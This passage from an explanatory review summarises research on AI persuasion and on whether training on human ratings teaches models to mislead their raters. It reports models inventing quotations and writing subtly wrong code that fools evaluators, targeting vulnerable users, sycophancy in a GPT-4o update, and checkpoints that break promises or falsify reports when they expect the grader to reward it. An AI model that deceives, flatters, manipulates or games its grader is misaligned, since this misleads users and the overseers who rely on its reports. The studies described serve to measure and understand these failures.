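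The network was trained on data from 484 people. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The simulated player had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the simulated shift from 50% also occurred in people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of participants. Some shortfall was likely even without such differences, because an adversary trained on the network exploits the network's errors as well as its correct predictions.

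In simulated games, the adversary typically began with a run of rewards on the target, then spaced them out to save the rest for later. If the player chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back to the target. Against them, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on exactly the turns when they went back.

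The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple rule that adjusts the estimated value of each option after every result. They then tested each adversary against the other's opponent. The table gives the share of simulated choices that went to the target.

| Adversary trained against | Playing the model of people | Playing Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
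| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.4% |

An adversary with the wrong model of its opponent lost more than two thirds of its effect. Most of the adversary's success therefore depended on knowing how that kind of opponent behaves, rather than on tricks that work on any learner.

The second game tested attention. Players pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the person was playing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that a short burst of concentration wasn't sufficient. A rater who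 looks for occasional bad answers among many good ones has a similar task.

The third was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round the player received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. Both succeeded with new people (209 and 155, respectively), though slightly less well than in simulation. The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which resembles that of Rushing's trusted adviser.

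These experiments are strong evidence that a search against a model of people can transfer to real people. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because the adversaries changed rewards and timing rather than making arguments. The 20-point shift in the first game was also measured against an even split. A psychologist might have achieved part of it with a reward schedule designed by hand, so the model's own contribution could be smaller.

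### Rewriting the explanations of AI advice

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the participants were closer to overseers, because they decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation. Each person judged 15 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation, a list of numbers showing how much each feature of the case had counted for or against it.

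The researchers collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time across tasks. The researchers then searched for explanations that would push the predicted decision towards a target. In the reoffending task, the target was to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. In the income task, it was to predict that men earned more than $50,000 and women earned less.

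The search started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step. The numbers only had to add up to a total that supported the AI's recommendation, so the explanations could have nothing to do with how the AI had reached its answer. The recommendations stayed the same, so any change in people's decisions came from the explanations.

In each task, 65 to 92 new people saw the manipulated explanations, while others saw explanations from two standard methods. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference in false positive and false negative rates between groups, such as Black and white defendants. The manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives for income and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives for biased texts. The evidence for toxic texts was marginal. Three of the eight comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce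 fewer than one on average, so the effect seems real but inconsistent.

The same method also worked for a helpful purpose. When the target was the answer most likely to be right, according to a formula that combined human and AI judgments, the new explanations improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic texts, where people already got more than 80% right.

Participants apparently noticed little, but the evidence for this is indirect. The researchers didn't ask them whether anything seemed wrong, so the number who became suspicious is unknown. Participants rated the manipulated explanations about the same as the standard ones on qualities such as usefulness, transparency and fit with their own reasoning. Each person saw only one type of explanation, which made it hard to tell that anything was unusual. An expert who had worked with the same AI for months might be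 more likely to notice the manipulation.

A model that mispredicted at least a fifth of decisions could still be used to shift them. One reason may be that the search could set every number freely, while a search for persuasive text is limited to messages that a generator would plausibly write. The participants also could not check an explanation against how the AI actually worked. Raters are often in the same position when an AI explains how it reached an answer.

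### Selecting replies in political conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most direct test with persuasive messages in 2025. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations from their first study, then tested it on new participants in two more. At every turn, the reward model chose among 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third. Other participants talked to the same language models without this selection. The full project involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues, and conversations averaged about seven turns and nine minutes.

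The table shows how many percentage points selection added to the persuasive effect.

| Models writing the replies | Candidates per turn | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open Llama models, second study | 12 | +2.32 |
| Commercial models, second study | 12 | −0.08 |
| Commercial models, third study | 20 | +0.80 |
| Commercial models, both studies combined | 12 or 20 | +0.63 |

Selection makes open models substantially more persuasive. It raised the effect of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Achieving the average gain of 2.32 points without selection would take nearly twenty times as much computing power in training, according to the study's trend for open models.

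A simpler use of the same kind of data failed. The researchers trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but the effect rose by only 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A likely reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, and imitation copies whatever the AI happened to say to them. A reward model also learns from the failures and can take into account what the participant has said, so it has a better chance of distinguishing the effect of a good reply from the effect of a receptive participant.

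For commercial models, selection had no measurable effect in the second study and little in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which fits the formula gain = ρσm(n). If we treat a conversation as a single choice among n candidates, the open models' gain of 2.32 implies that ρσ was 1.42. The commercial models' gain of 0.80 in the third study, which used more candidates, implies a ρσ of 0.43, or 70% lower.

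A modest loss of variety could cause a fall of that size. If the reward model's errors stay the same size, less variety lowers the correlation ρ as well as the spread σ. If ρ starts at 0.3, halving σ lowers ρ to about 0.16 and reduces the gain by almost three quarters.

Two other explanations are less convincing. The first is that commercial models had already moved people as far as they would go, but a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. The second is that the reward model had not been trained on commercial models' style, but the researchers describe its training conversations as ones with GPT-4o, one of the commercial models they tested. The explanation that the candidates were too uniform is still a conjecture, and selection might add more to strong models if a persuader asked for more varied candidates.

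The researchers also restricted variety by making every candidate reply follow the one strategy, out of eight, that they had assigned to the conversation. They did this to isolate what selection adds beyond the choice of strategy, and they regard their result as a likely lower bound. Effects differed between strategies, with 10.6 points when the AI was told to concentrate on facts and evidence and 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

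That difference of 2.3 points is about what the reward model added for open models, but it took one instruction rather than tens of thousands of conversations. Holding a conversation had a larger effect than either the instruction or the reward model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points further in conversation than with a 200-word written message.

It isn't clear what the reward model was selecting for. Replies chosen with it contained more factual claims, about 1.15 more per conversation for the open models, and slightly more of the claims were inaccurate. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the additional claims would account for 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest might come from better timing, more relevant claims or better answers to what the participant had just said.

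#### Personal information

Knowing more about each participant helped very little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons for it into the AI's instructions, trained the persuading model on conversations labelled with personal data, and built a version of the reward model that used the same data, which included nine demographic and political facts such as age and party. Together, the methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than 1 point in any study.

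In Christiano's example, someone builds a model of Bob to win his vote. The personalized reward model is a crude version of that, and it found few messages that worked on one person but not on others. This fits the earlier finding that language models predict overall effects better than interactions. But the model had only nine facts and a paragraph of reasons to describe each person. An assistant with years of a user's messages would have much more information, and this experiment doesn't show how much that would add.

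There is also no evidence on whether the selected replies had lasting effects. A month after the first study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, but those conversations predated the reward model. The reward model learned from opinions people stated immediately after a conversation, so its training did not favor replies that they would still find convincing a month later.

### What AI reaches without a reward model

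The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how persuasive leading models are when no reward model picks their replies. The researchers told models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to focus on facts. In the first two studies, AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points compared with a control group that discussed a non-political topic with an AI. It moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation.

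Debaters are used to persuading judges, so the researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. AI outperformed them by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

A final study measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

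The 0.63 points that selection added for commercial models is small compared with 13.9 points. The comparison is rough, because the two projects used different issues and mostly different models. It also understates what other forms of selection contributed. The instruction to concentrate on facts was itself the most successful of eight strategies tested on thousands of real people, a small search that needed no model of its audience. Developers also train commercial models on human ratings before release, so reward models may already have shaped how these models argue.

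For now, a campaign that can use the best commercial models would probably gain more from writing good instructions than from building its own reward model. A reward model is more useful to someone who depends on a small open model, for instance because commercial providers refuse the work. Building a reward model requires conversations labelled with how much each person's view changed. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because they thought the rest could be used to train persuasion models.

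### Persuaders trained on simulated people

Reinforcement learning could in principle achieve more than choosing among 12 or 20 replies, but it needs far more conversations than researchers can practically hold with people, so they use simulated respondents. This produces large improvements in simulation, but it is much less certain that they carry over to people.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, start from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how much someone can influence a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is good and will buy only if the chance is at least 50%. A seller who always reveals the truth makes a sale 30% of the time. A seller who openly commits to recommending every good product and three in seven of the bad ones makes a sale 60% of the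 time, because a buyer who knows this rule and reasons correctly will conclude that a recommended product has exactly a 50% chance of being good.

Cheng and You replaced the rational listener with a language model that stated its position on a seven-point scale. They trained a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, to move that position. Training raised its average gain over three rounds of conversation from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved results against two other simulated listeners, so the persuader hadn't merely learned to exploit a quirk of one listener.

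But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the same persuader gained 0.21 points with one listener and 1.34 with another. If two language models differ this much in how easily they change position, a gain of 0.17 points with one of them is weak evidence of what would happen with a person. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable. These readers mostly judged that they were, but nobody tested the trained persuader on a human listener.

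In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a more stubborn listener. It has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of being pressured, and follows written rules about when to accept, refuse or end the conversation. In one scenario, a hospital executive has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped invent.

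Their training method uses something no persuader can get from a person. After each reply, the researchers made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the simulated listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was convincing, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model. The listener's belief B is the average of P(yes) − P(no) over the three questions, and the reward for turn t is

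reward = (B at turn t − B at turn t−1) / 2.

If the listener's belief rises from −0.4 to 0.2, the persuader earns 0.3. It also earns a larger final reward, which depends mainly on whether the listener accepts.

A model with 4 billion parameters, trained with both rewards, won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The same model trained only on final outcomes reached 35.8%, and the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%. With different simulated listeners, acceptance ranged from 45% to 75%. The trained model learned to ask first about the listener's concerns, then offer specific plans and ask for a commitment.

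The result depended on the weight given to the turn-by-turn reward. When Liu and colleagues doubled that weight, the listener's measured belief was just as high in the end, but acceptance fell to 30%. The persuader had become good at improving the listener's answers to three questions without getting the listener to agree. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of failure with reward models, and in this case it appeared before any real person was involved.

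Liu and colleagues did not test the persuader on people, and there are reasons to doubt that the 52.5% would hold with them. A simulated doctor who gives up his protocol loses nothing. The listener's rules also favor resolving each concern and not repeating an argument, and every persuader's instructions recommend much the same behavior. The researchers acknowledge that success partly measures how well a model follows those instructions.

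Dezfouli and colleagues also trained their adversaries entirely in simulation, and most of the effect carried over to real people. But their simulated players were fitted to data from hundreds of people playing the same game. The simulated listeners in these two persuasion experiments are general language models given instructions, and were not fitted to how people respond to such conversations.

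In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a persuader on both simulated and human listeners. The persuader is an AI operator that phones residents in the path of a wildfire and tries to get them to leave. DiPS (Dialogue Policy Selection) learned from recorded conversations to predict which of several persuasion styles was most likely to end in evacuation, given what the resident had just said. At each turn it chose a style, and a language model wrote the reply. The researchers compared DiPS with a language model given no examples and with one that could look up replies from all the recorded conversations.

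The researchers first used simulated residents. They then asked people to play the same characters in a text chat and say whether the operator had convinced them.

| Method | Simulated residents persuaded | People persuaded, average over characters | People persuaded, by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 44 of 54 |
| Language model without examples | 81% | 74% | 42 of 54 |
| Language model with examples | 78% | 68% | 35 of 54 |

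DiPS came last in simulation but first with people, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have discarded it. The reversal is less certain than the percentages suggest, because DiPS beat the model without examples by only two conversations out of 54. The published averages also give equal weight to every character, including some who appeared in only two conversations per method. But the simulation clearly predicted results for some characters poorly. For Mary, a 77-year-old who lives with her dog, DiPS failed in all three simulated conversations but succeeded in seven of eight with people, while the method with examples succeeded in all three simulated conversations but in only two of eight with people.

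People also asked for things that the AI couldn't handle. The character Ross is stranded on the road with elderly passengers and needs a vehicle. In an earlier study, human operators persuaded him in 93% of conversations, while the three AI methods together persuaded him in 50%. The AI operators often sounded plausible but didn't commit to sending anyone. The success rate was around 80% when participants kept to the expected story and between 47% and 60% when they departed from it. The participants weren't in danger, and real residents would presumably depart from the story more often.

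Zhang and colleagues then revised the simulation using what they had learned from people. They gave each simulated resident an explicit obstacle. Ross, for example, would now leave only with a definite transport plan. They also gave DiPS fuller descriptions of its persuasion styles. In the new simulation, DiPS scored 92%, compared with 88% and 78% for the other two methods. This matches the order found with people, but the researchers already knew that order when they made the changes, and they have not yet tested the revised system on new participants.

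## Whether training on ratings teaches AI to persuade its raters

Developers use human ratings as a stand-in for how correct and useful an AI's answers are, and train the AI to earn high ratings. But raters sometimes approve bad answers, and training reinforces those answers too. The AI can therefore learn to win approval for answers that don't deserve it, even though developers rarely intend to train it to persuade.

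### How habits spread

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, along with any features they share. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers sound confident and half sound hesitant, and raters approve 60% of the confident ones and 50% of the hesitant ones. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to their approval, this ten-point bias compounds, and the share of answers that sound confident rises to 54.5% after one round, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty.

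Evolutionary biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. When copies keep the trait unchanged, it reduces to

change in the average trait = covariance of reward and trait / average reward.

In the example, the covariance is 0.025 and the average approval is 0.55, which gives the rise of 4.5 points in the first round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language model training. In its toy example, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but quality was correlated with a second trait. The second trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait to begin with, training couldn't change how common it was.

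Confident answers can therefore become more common even if raters never make a mistake. If 60% of the confident answers and 50% of the hesitant ones are correct, and raters approve exactly the correct ones, the share of confident answers rises by 4.5 percentage points in the first round. The chatbot may then sound confident on new questions whether or not it can answer them, which makes confidence a less reliable sign of correctness for the next rater.

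Many of raters' mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving assertive, long or flattering answers. According to Wen and colleagues, when Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, its replies became longer and worse. The best-known example is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with their opinions or praising their work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people are more likely to prefer a reply that matches their views, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

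An AI can have all these habits without representing its raters at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study something more worrying, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking AI represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. An AI with fixed habits can behave identically in training, but only a reward-seeker changes its behaviour to match when its beliefs about the grader change.

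The difference matters for oversight. If raters learn to mark down needless confidence, further training should weaken a model's habit of sounding confident. A model that seeks reward would also stop sounding so confident, but it would keep looking for mistakes the raters still make.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether ordinary training makes an AI more misleading to real people. They used two small language models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs to solve algorithm puzzles. People judged each model's output from before and after reinforcement learning.

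For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments with no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two AI systems. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how evaluators check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. This crude rule correlated with human judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63). It predicted human judgments better than actual correctness did, which correlated with them at only 0.49.

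Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, evaluated answers to questions and had three minutes for each question. Ten students experienced in Python evaluated programs, had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of a model they were judging. The researchers sampled 250 problems for each task.

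Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their output more often and made more mistakes in judging it. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
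|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, unhurried evaluators | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The 58.5% error rate is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection, which is an error when the answer is right. That rule can't explain why evaluators approved more wrong answers, since "not sure" never counted as approval. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase either. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

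The reward model built from careful, unhurried judgments increased approval of wrong answers by 24.1 points, about as much as the one built from casual votes. Evidently, a reward model can learn which arguments careful people tend to accept without learning to check arguments as they do.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the models misled them. Before training, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers badly. It might begin by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up quotations with economic statistics about academic publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

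The trained model's programs avoided the obvious errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. In the paper's examples, wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator had written, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3%, but it was easier to reject because its mistake was easy to see.

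In this case, what the AI learned from a very simple judgment model transferred to people, which could have happened without the AI modelling the evaluators. Rewarding programs for handling simple cases favors programs that do so, and people in a hurry also think of simple cases.

#### Training on true correctness

Reinforcement learning of any kind might make wrong answers more convincing, so the researchers also trained the models with a reward for correctness, which required programs to pass every test and answers to be right. Evaluators judged the outputs for a random 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the human-like rewards.

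The improvement in correctness shows that the models had room to get better at the tasks, but training on approval had not led them to do so. For programs, the comparison is fairly clean, and evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. For questions, the new reward did not depend on the arguments, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". The control for that task therefore removed the reward for explaining well along with the reward for misleading.

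The time limit also matters. The passages average very roughly 3,800 words, which would take most adults about 16 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to trust the AI's argument or search for a few relevant sentences. Raters often work under such pressure, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if they had time to read the whole passage. The models were also weak by today's standards. A stronger model would presumably gain approval by answering most of these questions correctly, so testing for the same danger would require harder tasks, where raters struggle even without time pressure.

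### Treating susceptible users differently

Companies can train AI on what users do, such as clicking a thumbs-up button, as well as on ratings from paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) simulated this by training language models on feedback from artificial users in settings that resembled practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception.

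Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. If manipulation raised approval by 30 points among vulnerable users and lowered it by 10 points among the rest, manipulating everyone would reduce average approval by 9.2 points, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would raise average approval by 0.6 points, so training would reinforce it as long as the model could tell the two groups apart.

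Selective manipulation is also hard to find. If a developer reads 100 conversations chosen at random, about two will be with vulnerable users, and there is a 13% chance that none will be. The manipulation also hardly changes average satisfaction scores. A developer is more likely to find it by reading conversations with users who seem lonely, credulous or unwell.

This behaviour falls somewhere between a habit the AI applies to everyone and reward-seeking. The AI's behaviour depends on who is judging it, but it could have learned to link certain cues directly to certain replies, with no general aim of pleasing its grader. Because the users were simulated, the researchers partly invented their weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist and the cues are available, but not how common they are among real users or how clear their cues are.

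### Two cases from 2025

OpenAI soon provided an example with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Within days, users were sharing absurd praise they had received from the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

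In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, but the company acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable replies.

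Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that they like it for bad reasons, because it relies on the same judgments as the training. Wen and colleagues had warned that developers, being human too, might not notice this sort of failure.

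In this case, the public noticed almost at once. Flattery is easy to recognize when thousands of people compare experiences, especially when it is aimed at someone else. People are much less likely to notice an invented statistic in an argument about academic publishing.

The other case is selection among finished models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare them without seeing their names, and companies advertise their places in the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the scores they wanted. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

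Choosing the best of these variants is best-of-n selection using real raters' votes instead of a judgment model. By the earlier formula, the best of 27 leads the average by about two standard deviations. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If the variants' true appeal varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would lead the average variant by about 40 points, enough to win about 56% of votes against it. If the variants were equally appealing and their scores differed only because each had received a limited number of votes, the winner's published score would overstate its appeal.

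Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned that this is unfair to companies that test fewer variants. The leaderboard's operators disagreed, arguing that it isn't unfair to a company when a competitor chooses to submit more models. The more serious possibility for oversight is that the winner really does appeal more to voters. Someone who types a question and compares two replies for a minute can easily reward tone and layout.

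Meta's results suggest how far appeal can depend on such things. Meta entered an experimental version of a Llama 4 model, optimized for conversation, and it took second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta had released for download later ranked 32nd. The gap reflects extra tuning as well as any selection, and a chattier model may be better for some purposes. But a developer who chose the model by its leaderboard rank would have been misled about the version available to use.

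### Aiming at the grader

Habits, combined with cues about users, are enough to explain these cases, so none of them shows an AI that represents its grader and tries to please it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked for reward-seeking directly by changing what a model believed about its grader.

#### The method

The researchers chose questions of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They wrote thousands of fake documents, including news articles, memos and meeting transcripts, in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If the model optimizes for the grader's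 score, the first copy should use more comprehensions than the second.

The documents have to describe both parties' preferences because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it. A model might then have used comprehensions because it concluded that users wanted them too. Giving the parties opposing preferences removes that explanation.

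The researchers planted beliefs through training rather than instructions because a capable model may recognize an instruction about the grader as a test. When they mentioned the conflict in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

They measured the result as a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, and p₂ is how often it uses that style when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

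To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about two of the versions, but the one trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attributed this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favored the grader.

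#### What happened during training

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed only to raise the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the public o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the model's behavior changed much less, so it was not just becoming more responsive to planted beliefs in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and ethical dilemmas.

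The promise task involves honesty, whereas quotation marks and loops hardly matter to anyone. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
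|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the drop to 9% when it learned that honesty was rewarded. Its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

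The model's written reasoning often made the motive explicit. One example noted that the leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure, concluded that the grader wouldn't pass an honest admission of defeat, and set out a plan to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't show how often it occurs. On a separate set of tests designed to bring out such behaviour, 30% to 32% of transcripts from early and late checkpoints included discussion of the grader. That figure hardly changed while the model's sensitivity to beliefs about the grader grew, which suggests that counting such remarks is a poor way to measure the tendency.

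The internal activity of other companies' models provides some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In the later Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning became more common during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was helping it score higher.

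#### From automatic graders to people

The graders in the o3 experiment were programs that score code. An AI could learn to predict whether a program will pass a test without ever trying to predict whether a person will approve an essay, which is harder. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. They suggest that the same model might rely on habits that please users when it is in ordinary chat, but reason about its grader when it is working on long technical tasks that resemble its training.

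The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a student's attempt, for an AI safety course, to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This result is evidence against the idea that any such training produces a reward-seeker, but a single course project can't settle the matter, and Olmo 3 may differ from o3 in ability and in how much reinforcement learning it received.

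Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, but do so somewhat incoherently. This is roughly what one would expect from many separate habits that are beginning to resemble a common aim. But training on one bad habit can strengthen the general aim. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version, although the comparison concerned harmless matters of style.

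#### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training an AI on many kinds of tasks may not ensure that it learns the intended behavior, even if tricks that exploit one kind fail on others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

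Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training updates, divided evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 updates if there are ten kinds, but only ten if there are 1,000. A strategy of working out what the grader wants and supplying it can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases, so increasing the variety of tasks weakens narrow tricks but not this strategy.

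*Physics of RL* explores the same hypothesis in a toy model, where reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability must be offset by multiplying the variety of training by about the same factor. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking transfers between tasks, and how well it does so in a real AI has to be measured.

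Reward-seeking can be useful across many environments, but so can arithmetic and a sincere attempt to do what the developer wants, so this breadth doesn't distinguish it from more innocent traits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training might favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

An AI that aims at approval and one that aims at the developer's intention earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, as with the human simulator and the direct translator. Suppose graders make predictable mistakes on 2% of tasks, and the approval-seeker exploits all of them while the other AI loses the reward each time. If the two strategies began equally common in the simple selection process described at the start, approval-seeking would make up 98% of the total after 200 rounds. Adding more kinds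 of task wouldn't close that gap if people make similar mistakes on the new ones.

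## Whether optimizing for persuasion favours false claims

If true arguments persuade people better than false ones, a search for persuasive messages will mostly return true ones. An accurate model of human judgment would then do some good even when its user cares only about persuading people. But if false arguments persuade just as well, the search will return them just as readily.

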